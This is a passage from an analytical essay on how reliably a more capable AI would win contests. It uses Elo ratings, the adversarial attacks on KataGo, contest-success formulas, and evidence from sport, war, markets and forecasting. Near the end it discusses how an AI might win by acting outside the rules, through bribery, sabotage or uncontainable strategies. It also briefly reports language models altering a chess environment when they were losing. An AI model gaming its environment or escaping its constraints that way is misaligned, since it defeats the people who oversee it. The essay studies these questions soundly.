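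KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others. The second defence alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, over several rounds. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, in case the original design was at fault. Newly trained attackers then won 91% of games against the first program, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

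In the 2024 tests, the defences made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it. They worked against some of the attacks that the programs had already seen, but new attacks still succeeded reliably, and most of these were variations on the ring. The retrained programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples of the danger but not the general rule, which a human player picks up from a few games.

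The attackers played huge numbers of practice games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and they could look inside its network. Few opponents get these advantages. Someone who had never heard of the attack would still lose to KataGo.

### Why one number cannot hold a cycle

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker. No set of ratings can represent this cycle. If the attacker is rated above KataGo and KataGo above the amateur, the attacker is also rated above the amateur, so the formula favours the attacker in a game it loses.

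The ratings produced by such a cycle depend on who plays whom. Suppose the attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo, KataGo always beats the amateur, the amateur always beats the attacker, and each pair plays equally often. Each player then scores about half the available points, so the best-fitting ratings lie within 14 points of each other. They give KataGo about a 51% chance of beating the amateur, although it always does. The ratings match each player's total score but badly mispredict every pairing. If the attacker and the amateur never meet, the system instead puts the attacker about 600 points above KataGo and predicts that it will easily beat the amateur.

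Adding up rating gaps can also fail when there are no cycles at all. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo*, show that Elo ratings can misrepresent even simple games in which the better player is always the favourite. They propose giving each player two numbers, a skill u and a consistency v. In units that match the chess formula,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(u_A v_B − u_B v_A)))

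If everyone's consistency is 1, the exponent depends only on the difference in skill, and this is the ordinary Elo model with skill u equal to the rating divided by 400. Suppose A has a skill of 2, B has 1 and C has 0. A and B have a consistency of 1, but C has only 0.5. A's odds against B are 10 to 1, and B's odds against C are about 3.2 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives A odds of 32 to 1 against C, but the formula gives only 10 to 1. C is the weakest of the three, but his erratic results give him a better chance against A than the multiplied odds suggest.

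If every player's consistency is positive, dividing each player's skill by their consistency still ranks them. If some consistencies are negative, the same formula can describe rock-paper-scissors. Adding consistency therefore lets a rating system represent some cycles, but someone still has to play the games that reveal them. For example, nobody could have worked out the attack on KataGo from its results against ordinary opponents.

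Cycles are most common at middle levels of play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, examined games such as tic-tac-toe, Go and StarCraft II and found that their strategies form a shape like a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, and wide in the middle, where there are many ways to be fairly good, each with its own weaknesses. It narrows again towards perfect play.

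Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must become less common at the very top, because an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average to anyone. Ratings should therefore become a better guide as players approach perfect play, but it is hard to know how close they are. KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet it lost 97% of its games against a program that amateurs can beat, which a nearly perfect player would not do.

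The same picture may explain why KataGo had the fault. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that a program in the wide part of the top needs to train against varied opponents, because beating one style doesn't prevent it from losing to another. KataGo trained mainly by playing itself, and nothing in that training led it to build a ring and then attack it. Tseng and colleagues likewise named a lack of variety in training as one of the two main obstacles to a defence, along with the failure to generalise from known attacks.

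A forecaster may most need to know what the weaker side has had a chance to study. Before anyone found the ring attack, the usual forecast that Pelrine would almost certainly lose to KataGo would have been correct. Learning the attack made him little better against other people, so his rating would hardly have changed, but his expected score against the bot rose from almost zero to more than 0.9.

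## Evidence from sport, war, markets and forecasting

Most contests outside board games have no rating list, so people judge a side's strength by resources such as soldiers, money or hours of work. Economists convert these resources into a chance of winning with a contest success function, which Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe as common in work on tournaments, conflict, sport and lobbying for favours.

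### From effort to a chance of winning

In the formula that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed, the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, C₁ and C₂:

p₁ / p₂ = (C₁ / C₂)^m

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' chances of winning, and m sets how decisive an advantage is. Hirshleifer (1989) called m the "mass effect parameter" in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*.

| m | Chance of winning with twice the effort | With ten times the effort |
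|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.9% |

In Tullock's formula, if m is 1 or less, each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. If m is above 1, extra effort at first helps more and more. As m grows without limit, even a slightly larger side becomes certain to win, as in Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, the effect of computing power on the chance of winning followed the formula with m at 1.25.

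Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C₁ − C₂)))

This is the logistic curve again, and it is exactly the Elo formula if C₁ and C₂ are Elo ratings and k is ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058. Tullock's formula gives the same curve if a rating measures the logarithm of effort. Doubling a side's effort then adds 120 × m rating points.

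The two formulas can give very different forecasts. Suppose one army has 200 soldiers and the other 100. With m at 1, Tullock's formula gives the larger army a 67% chance of winning, and with k at 0.02, Hirshleifer's gives it 88%. If each side then receives 900 more soldiers, Tullock's figure falls to 52% and Hirshleifer's stays at 88%. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) notes that Tullock's formula gives the same answer when both sides' resources grow in proportion, but Hirshleifer's does not. We therefore can't tell from small contests what happens in large ones unless we know which formula applies.

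Hirshleifer expected the ratio to matter on a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference fitted better where the loser can hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under the difference formula, a side that makes no effort still has some chance of success, or keeps some share of the prize.

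Each side also chooses how much effort to make. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, with k at 0.04, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side puts in about 66 units of effort, the second does best by putting in none, and the first succeeds with probability 0.93. A stronger side that cares less about the prize than its opponent may commit too little effort to use its advantage.

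### How often the better team wins

Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, used betting odds to estimate the strength of teams in the four main North American sports leagues. They collected the odds for almost every regular-season game from 2006 to 2016 and checked that teams won about as often as the odds implied. They estimated each team's strength week by week, allowing for home advantage, then repeatedly picked two teams at random from the same week and calculated how often the better one would win on neutral ground.

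The table converts their estimates of team strength to the Elo scale.

| League | Median chance that the better team wins | Equivalent rating gap | Standard deviation of team ratings | Chance of beating an equal team at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA (basketball) | 67% | 123 | 115 | 62% |
| NFL (American football) | 64% | 100 | 97 | 59% |
| NHL (ice hockey) | 57% | 49 | 43 | 55.5% |
| MLB (baseball) | 56% | 42 | 32 | 54% |

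Playing more games makes the better team more likely to come out ahead, but baseball needs many more games than basketball. At the median figures, the better basketball team wins a best-of-seven series 83% of the time and the better baseball team 63% of the time. The baseball team would need a series of about 63 games to reach 83%. Lopez and colleagues simulated 16-team knockout tournaments and found that baseball would need rounds of about 75 games to favour the best teams as much as basketball does with seven. Ben-Naim and colleagues estimated that the strongest team finishes the season with the best record only about 31% of the time in baseball, despite playing 162 games, and 45% of the time in basketball.

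Duersch and colleagues measured the spread of ratings in backgammon and in chess with half the results replaced by coin flips. Baseball's spread lies between the two. Luck only partly explains why it is so narrow, because the teams are also close in strength. The leagues usually give their worst teams the first choice of new players. Lopez and colleagues found that team strengths move 31% to 46% of the way back to the average between seasons.

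The strongest team in the data, the 2007 New England Patriots, had an 87% chance of beating an average team on neutral ground. It won all 16 regular-season games and then lost the Super Bowl. The 56% figure for baseball, like the league's upset rate, does not limit how often a much better team could win. Betting odds are a good measure of a team's strength because they include most of what the public knows about it.

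### Large states against small ones

States at war often differ far more in size than professional sports teams do in skill, yet the larger side has lost a surprising share of wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and counted only wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

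His 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers 200 such wars from 1800 to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its share of wins fell with each half-century. The last column of the table comes from the earlier article, which had data on strategy for somewhat fewer wars.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Wars in which the sides used opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
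| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The fall from 88% to 49% is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so these percentages are win probabilities, and the stronger side's expected score would be higher.

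Arreguín-Toft explains the results by the strategies the two sides used. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight, as in guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76% of wars when both sides used the same kind of strategy and 37% when they used opposite kinds. Wars with opposite strategies also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7. He argues that long wars favour the weak because people in the stronger country expect a quick victory and lose patience. After 1945 the great powers trained for tank battles against each other, while many rebel movements copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaign.

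Strategy can't account for most of the trend, though. If the stronger side's chances had stayed at 76% and 37%, the rise in opposite strategies from 5.9% to 22.2% of wars would have lowered its overall share of wins from about 74% to 67%, a fall of about 6 points. The actual fall was 39 points. The coding may also exaggerate the effect of strategy. A bombing campaign could count as indirect if the attacker accepted civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast doubt on whether the bombing worked, so some campaigns entered that category partly because they were failing.

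Andrew Mack's older explanation, from 1975, is that the stronger side gives up first because only the weaker side is fighting for survival. This resembles Hirshleifer's example, except that here the side with more resources values the prize less. Arreguín-Toft objects that the gap in power was similar in every period, so on Mack's account the results should have been similar too. This is a fair objection to the idea that power alone determines what is at stake, but the stakes may have changed for other reasons, for instance because nationalism made people under foreign rule more willing to keep fighting.

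The measure of strength, population multiplied by troops, is probably the biggest problem. It leaves out training, leadership, weapons and determination. It also makes gaps look large, since a tenfold advantage can mean only 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers. By this measure, the United States and its allies were 53 times as strong as North Vietnam. American troops destroyed North Vietnam's regular units in most of their pitched battles, but they failed to defeat the guerrillas or secure an independent South Vietnam.

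Under Tullock's formula, this measure of strength predicts little about who wins. Stronger sides won 71.5% of wars, which is odds of 2.5 to 1, and each had at least a tenfold advantage before the halving, so m can be no higher than 0.4. For 1950 to 1999, m would be about zero, which would mean that population and troops made no difference. That is hard to believe, and some of the apparent weakness must come from which wars happen. A small country that expects to be crushed will often give in without fighting, so its defeat isn't counted.

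In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the standard ratio of military capabilities is barely better than guessing at predicting the outcomes of military disputes between states. They used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it predicted the outcomes about ten times better, so part of what looked like luck was information that the standard ratio left out. The 48.8% still rests on only 43 wars from the last half-century, and chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way.

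### How long a trading edge takes to show

Traders compete against everyone else in the market, and prices already reflect much of what the others know. Even a very good trader's edge therefore tends to be small compared with random price movements. Suppose a trader beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. By the same calculation as for poker, the trader's chance of being ahead of the market after T years is Φ(0.5√T). That chance is 58% after 57 days, 69% after a year and 87% after five years. The trader's average annual lead takes 16 years to reach twice its standard error.

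*Foresight Arena* (2026) gives a similar estimate for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On its scale, a program that guesses at random scores about 0.14 worse than the market, and 50 rounds of simulated forecasts were easily enough to detect that gap. Detecting a realistic advantage of 0.003 to 0.008 over the market would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions.

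Most of the trading contests held between language models in 2025 and 2026 were far too short to reveal edges of this size. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models traded with real money for 57 days from 12 January 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31% on the prediction market Kalshi. The same models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, a rival market, over the same period. The Kalshi losses are large enough to be informative, although the six results aren't independent because the models traded on the same events. The difference between the two sites means that a model's return depends heavily on where it trades, so it isn't a simple measure of skill.

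*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) uses much more data. In one system, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded cryptocurrencies for 21 days, and in another, about 100 programs at a time traded from June to August 2026. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. The researchers also replayed 416 situations from live trading to several leading models and couldn't distinguish the models by the quality of their decisions. Users' settings also affected the results. Accounts with one setting held 11% of the money at stake but suffered 62% of the forced closures that follow large losses.

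Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested language models for trading skill by replaying past markets. Unlike a live contest, a replay can be run many times, but a model may have memorized the prices. Wang therefore tested models both with and without the names that would identify the period, and showed them each headline only after the minute it was published. The study covered a rally, a long decline and a crash. In 91 runs of six models, none earned a significant alpha, the part of a return that general market movements and investment style can't explain. Those two factors accounted for a median of 78% of the return, and the models' picks did no better than randomly chosen stocks from the same sector.

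Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed used to vary its answers ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If these differences follow a bell curve, it would take about 43 runs of each model to detect a true difference of 2 points at two standard errors, even in a single market period. A public contest usually gives each model one run. For example, in a contest described in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), several models traded American shares every hour from November 2025, each with $10,000 in simulated money. Such a contest can expose reckless betting or a failure to follow the rules, but its final ranking is very weak evidence of which model trades best.

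More computing effort has not obviously helped. *Prediction Arena* found no link between how much research a model did and its results. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes live events in which people entered their own trading programs. Among 24 participants in one New York round, those whose programs processed more text tended to finish with less money, though this could be chance. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from processing more text, but a large benefit is unlikely.

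In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes meeting a founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another who said theirs was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them but granted that the second result could be luck. If every bet is fair, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million can't exceed 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy. The first result is therefore good evidence of skill if someone picked the trader in advance, but much weaker evidence if tens of thousands of people tried and Alexander heard from the one who succeeded.

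Luck and short records are thus enough to explain why these contests can't rank the models. They may also hide real edges in Wang's and Barton and colleagues' data. Opponents also set something like a skill ceiling, because the better the other traders are, the less remains for anyone to gain. A model that improves along with its rivals may earn nothing extra.

### AI systems and superforecasters

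Forecasting contests score each prediction without any trading. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

AI systems are quickly catching up with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) tested models on 464 questions and found that the best beat the average of a human crowd but were still clearly behind superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a continuing public test, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

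Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On questions generated from databases, such as economic statistics, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

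The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for the comparison in 2024 and uses statistics to adjust for the different questions that AI systems have answered since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares continually improving programs with a fixed human result. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that its adjustment gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The human sample is also small. *The copier line* counts 57 market questions and 521 database questions in the superforecasters' score, with equal weight given to each group.

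A program may also need less judgement than it seems to beat people on market questions, because it can copy the market price. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, analysed 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added almost no information to the price, and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but only one round had human forecasts to compare. If that result holds, good forecasters can still find information that market prices leave out, so a program that only matches the price has not reached the limit of forecasting skill.

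### How much error nobody can remove

Even a perfect forecaster has a Brier score above zero if events are uncertain. Someone who knows an event has an 80% chance of happening scores 0.04 when it happens and 0.64 when it doesn't, an average of 0.16. For an event with probability p, this unavoidable error is p(1 − p).

Sports odds show how large the unavoidable error can be. Lopez and colleagues calculated Brier scores of 0.194 for basketball and 0.241 for baseball, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. The odds were well calibrated, so most of the error comes from games that nobody could call with confidence. But how much error is unavoidable depends on what the forecaster knows. The researchers' own baseball model scored slightly worse than the odds, at 0.245, probably because it didn't account for who was pitching, which the bookmakers knew.

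On ForecastBench's market questions, the superforecasters' published result corresponds to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of about 0.06. A forecaster who knew the exact odds would get the same score if every question had a favourite with a 94% chance. The score could equally mean that most of the answers were nearly certain and the superforecasters missed something. Because people achieved this score, the unavoidable error on those questions can't be much more than 0.06, about a quarter of what someone answering 50% would score. This limit may not apply to longer forecasts, since Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers so far are mostly short-term.

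In 2025 superforecasters scored 0.02 better than the AI systems, so at least some of the systems' remaining error was avoidable. By mid-2026 that gap had closed, and human results no longer show how much room for improvement is left. If the two are level again in the new round of human forecasts, both may be near the limit of what can be predicted, or both may be missing the same things.

Identifying the best of several closely matched forecasters takes many questions. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), six leading models with web access predicted all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Claude came first with 897 points and GLM last with 813. When the researchers redrew the matches at random many times, Claude stayed first in only 54% of the draws. It led GPT by 22 points, with a margin of error of about 71 points. Shrinking that margin to 22 points would take about 1,100 matches, or more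 than ten World Cups.

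## What would make a more capable AI's success less certain than in chess

Chess favors the stronger player to an unusual degree. The sides start almost level, nothing is hidden, each player makes dozens of decisions, and a program can play millions of practice games before it faces a person. Few contests outside games have all these features. Writers who doubt that a more capable AI would reliably succeed usually point to a missing feature, and their critics reply that real contests also offer the stronger side opportunities that chess lacks.

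### Stalemates, head starts and allies

Skill alone can't beat a weaker player who can force a draw, as a careful adult can at tic-tac-toe. Similarly, anyone can block a decision that needs everyone's consent, so a government with a veto over a treaty needs no skill at negotiation to stop it. But a stalemate protects only a side that can accept the status quo, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that the tic-tac-toe draw holds only while both players stay within the game. For example, a program that could turn its circuits into a radio and get online might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

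Unequal resources can outweigh skill, as the games against Stockfish without its queen showed. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people gained it through knowledge and technology. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. On this view, even a very capable new AI would start at a large disadvantage if it had no money, factories or allies.

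*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether hard problems limit what extra intelligence can achieve, argues that small advantages compound. If a firm starts with a tenth of its rival's capital and gains on it by 10% a year, it catches up in about 24 years. At 50% a year, it takes less than six. A head start therefore gives the less capable side time, and much depends on whether it uses that time to stop the newcomer from growing.

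Nobody may help a chess player during a game, but rivals in business or war can combine. In Tullock's formula, m sets how decisive an advantage is. Suppose the leader has two units of effort and each of three rivals has one. If m is 1, the leader wins 40% of the time whether or not the rivals combine. If m is 3, the leader wins 73% of the time against three separate rivals but only 23% against all three together. So alliances help most in contests that superior strength would otherwise settle. But allies can also defect, and if one of the three joins the leader, the leader's chance rises from 23% to 77%.

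### How far chaos limits a planner

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two kinds of task that leave little room to improve on human skill. Some, like tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and others are so hard that even an unlimited intelligence would do them badly. They include many predictions about chaotic systems among the hard tasks, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. After about ten days, a weather simulation is less accurate than a guess based on past records for the same place.

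In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead a pinball's path can be predicted. Each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces, the error has grown 244 million times, so an error the width of an atom becomes a couple of centimetres, about the size of a disk. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces, and quantum uncertainty rules out unlimited precision.

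Heninger and Johnson allow that intelligence may be useful against chaos. The averages of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't, although in some systems the averages drift unpredictably too. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and suspect that this makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. They leave open whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty.

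The blog post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also show that humans can't plan. Ruling out a far better planner would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world. The post also quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that what we cannot predict, we shall control. For example, a double pendulum can swing chaotically, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright.

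Good pinball players do something similar when they keep the ball away from the disks. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argued that control usually looks like this, and that only a fool gets into situations that demand genius. Another LessWrong commenter, responding to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expected a good planner to choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

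These replies convincingly rebut the idea that chaos makes planning hopeless, but they are weaker where the rules or an opponent force the players into the chaotic part of the contest. A pinball player can't avoid the disks for ever, and a general can't postpone every battle until the weather clears. Even then, chaos only makes the result more like a coin toss, which moves the stronger side's chance of winning towards one half but no lower.

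### Slow experiments and contests without rehearsal

AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares this with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar loop, as better cars gathered better data. That process took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. The essay predicts similar delays wherever knowledge comes from experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy.

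Testing on past records is quicker but can mislead. A sepsis-prediction tool sold by the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis.

When experiments are slow, each side can run fewer of them, so luck has less chance to average out. The delay itself affects both sides and doesn't obviously help the weaker one. Suppose two firms are racing to find a drug and each runs one trial a year. The better firm's trials succeed half the time and the other firm's succeed a fifth of the time. The better firm finishes first in 67% of races, ties in 17% and loses in 17%. A clever competitor may also avoid the slow experiment by changing the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse robots, which don't need to navigate as well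 as people do if the floor has barcodes.

A chess program can return to a position and try a different move. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the real world allows no such reset. If every step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, 60% of attempts survive ten steps but 0.6% survive a hundred. A system learning by trial and error would hardly ever see a long plan succeed.

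People have trouble learning without feedback too. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) cites a 1992 comparison of professions in which weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters performed well, and parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts performed badly. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst may face a new problem each time and never find out whether the analysis was correct.

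Still, a contest that happens only once may be made of familiar parts. Sotala also describes how superforecasters answered one-off questions, such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union, more accurately than professional analysts with access to classified data. Most of the superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. The weaker side hasn't rehearsed a one-off contest either. Above all, such a contest lacks a record from which anyone could estimate the gap in skill, so the forecast becomes less certain even if the gap is just as large.

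### Whether people are already near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that computers beat people so badly at chess because of human limitations, such as speed, that matter much less in most other work. They expect the unavoidable error in many other tasks to be high, and think people already perform close to the limit it sets. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

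Humans and AI are now very close in forecasting. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points a question, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the programs had trailed by 20 points. Alexander (2026) finds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is less clear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Good Judgment objects that the questions on ForecastBench don't cover the novel crises that decision-makers ask about.

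Forecasters disagree about how much more the programs can improve. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, also by Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people at about 70%. It responds to Daniel Reeves, whose 2010 study with colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and cinema takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games unpredictable. Professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on the simplest guess by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for sports markets.

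Alexander estimates how much forecasting could still improve by assuming that the gain from today's best people to the best possible AI would be as large as some earlier gain, such as the one from human to machine chess. If a market gives 50% to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%, by these admittedly rough estimates.

That improvement is larger than it looks. Suppose a forecaster always gives one side a 64% chance and is right 64% of the time. The forecaster then gives the actual outcome a 64% chance in 64% of cases and a 36% chance in the rest, which averages 54%. So an AI at the bottom of Alexander's range could pick the right side almost two times in three when the market odds are 50-50. At the top of the range, it could be right three times in four.

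The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to the essay's view. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and were paid to prepare. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children.

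The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the gap disappeared only when the AI had to write replies as short and as slow as a debater's, about 50 words every minute and a half.

As the essay observed about an earlier test, people often give to charity unprompted, so these results don't test the prediction about acting against one's interests. They show that the best human persuaders were well short of the limit of persuasion, and that most of the AI's advantage came from producing more text faster. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. A forecaster could safely predict that the AI would convert more people, but not that it would convert any particular opponent.

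Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since argued, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that AI can't overcome limits outside AI systems just by improving its own design. They accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revising. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), co-written with people who wrote a scenario of very rapid AI progress, applies the framework to the period before any "strong" artificial general intelligence. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026) defends the framework "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

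Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine the pace of its effects. This is a plausible argument about how soon AI will change society, but it bears much less on who would win a contest that had already begun.

### Long plans and many decisions

Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help less as plans get longer. Sophisticated models do better than rules of thumb over short periods, but beyond some point both do equally badly. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage. People can test an engineer's work on its own merits, but they can learn whether a ten-year strategy works only by following it.

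As evidence, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who later headed large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and men who became doctors about 1.2. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%. The comparison is only suggestive, because all these men fall within the narrow human range and firms also choose leaders for experience and connections. One commenter objected that scientists often pursue very long programmes while many companies focus on the next quarter. Another noted that an AI needs only one long plan that works.

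*Complexity no Bar to AI* takes nearly the opposite view of the effect of time, arguing that any one day's decisions owe little to intelligence, but that over a lifetime the noise cancels out and the advantage shows. Both views can be right, depending on whether the planner can change course. The friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport doesn't need to forecast the traffic at every junction, because he can respond to it when he gets there. Barak and Edelman's argument is strong against a plan that has to be fixed years ahead, but much weaker against one that is revised every week.

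Frequent decisions also let small advantages add up. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses an expected score of 0.94 for the chess program Komodo against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and calculates that Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. That calculation assumes no draws. If Komodo instead drew some games and lost none, it would fail to win about one match in 40,000. The essay also suggests that a shipping company would gain a major advantage by removing the last 1% or 2% of waste from its planning, since profits in that industry are only a few per cent of revenue.

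There is little evidence about strategy itself. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest to predict the success of 30 live crowdfunding projects. AI can evidently judge a business idea, but a crowdfunding campaign is a much shorter test than a ten-year strategy.

Barak and Edelman make a stronger argument about who the opponent would be. They expect a long-term AI to face people who use AI tools, so comparing it with unaided people exaggerates the gap. Correspondence chess shows how much such tools can help the weaker player.

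### Choosing the contest and leaving its rules

Unlike a chess player, who has to play the game in front of him, a poker professional can look for a table of beginners. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes a more elaborate version of this choice, drawn from Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency. The agency seldom needed to break strong encryption mathematically. It intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them, tapped cables between data centres, and got keys through legal orders or break-ins. An attacker who can try every defence needs only one to fail. If each of ten defences has an independent 90% chance of holding, all ten hold only 35% of the time.

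The weaker side may be the one that can choose the kind of contest. Guerrillas avoid pitched battles, and the amateurs who beat the Go program KataGo steered it into a kind of position it evaluated incorrectly.

A player has the most options when it can act outside the rules. In Yudkowsky's "logical" chess, nothing exists except the board and two players, and the rules are unalterable laws of physics. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists things a player could do in real chess, such as annoying the opponent, bribing him with sweets or a promise to let him win later games, drugging him, or sabotaging the cameras so that he seems to have cheated. Language models that were losing at chess have sometimes altered the game environment instead of playing on.

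Yudkowsky claims that most things in the world affect many others, so almost every real problem belongs, or for all we know might belong, to a rich domain, where we can't rule out unforeseen ways to succeed. Arbital's cautious rule is that if a superintelligence can do anything more complicated than report whether mathematical statements have proofs, we should give at least a one-in-three chance that it could succeed in ways we can't foresee. The companion article on uncontainability compares us to eleventh-century people looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. They wanted cooler houses but didn't know the physics they needed to see that the machine would work.

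The claim is a persuasive warning against declaring a contest safe because nobody can think of a way to lose it, but a weaker reason to expect the more capable side to win. Being unable to rule out a winning move doesn't show that one exists, or that the AI would find it in time. Many of the moves on Arbital's list are also open to the weaker player, and several require nerve more than intelligence. For example, anyone could beat Stockfish by unplugging the computer, if that counted as a win. Outside the rules, the side that understands and controls more of the surroundings has the advantage, and at the start that may well be people.

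### Two firms bidding for one licence

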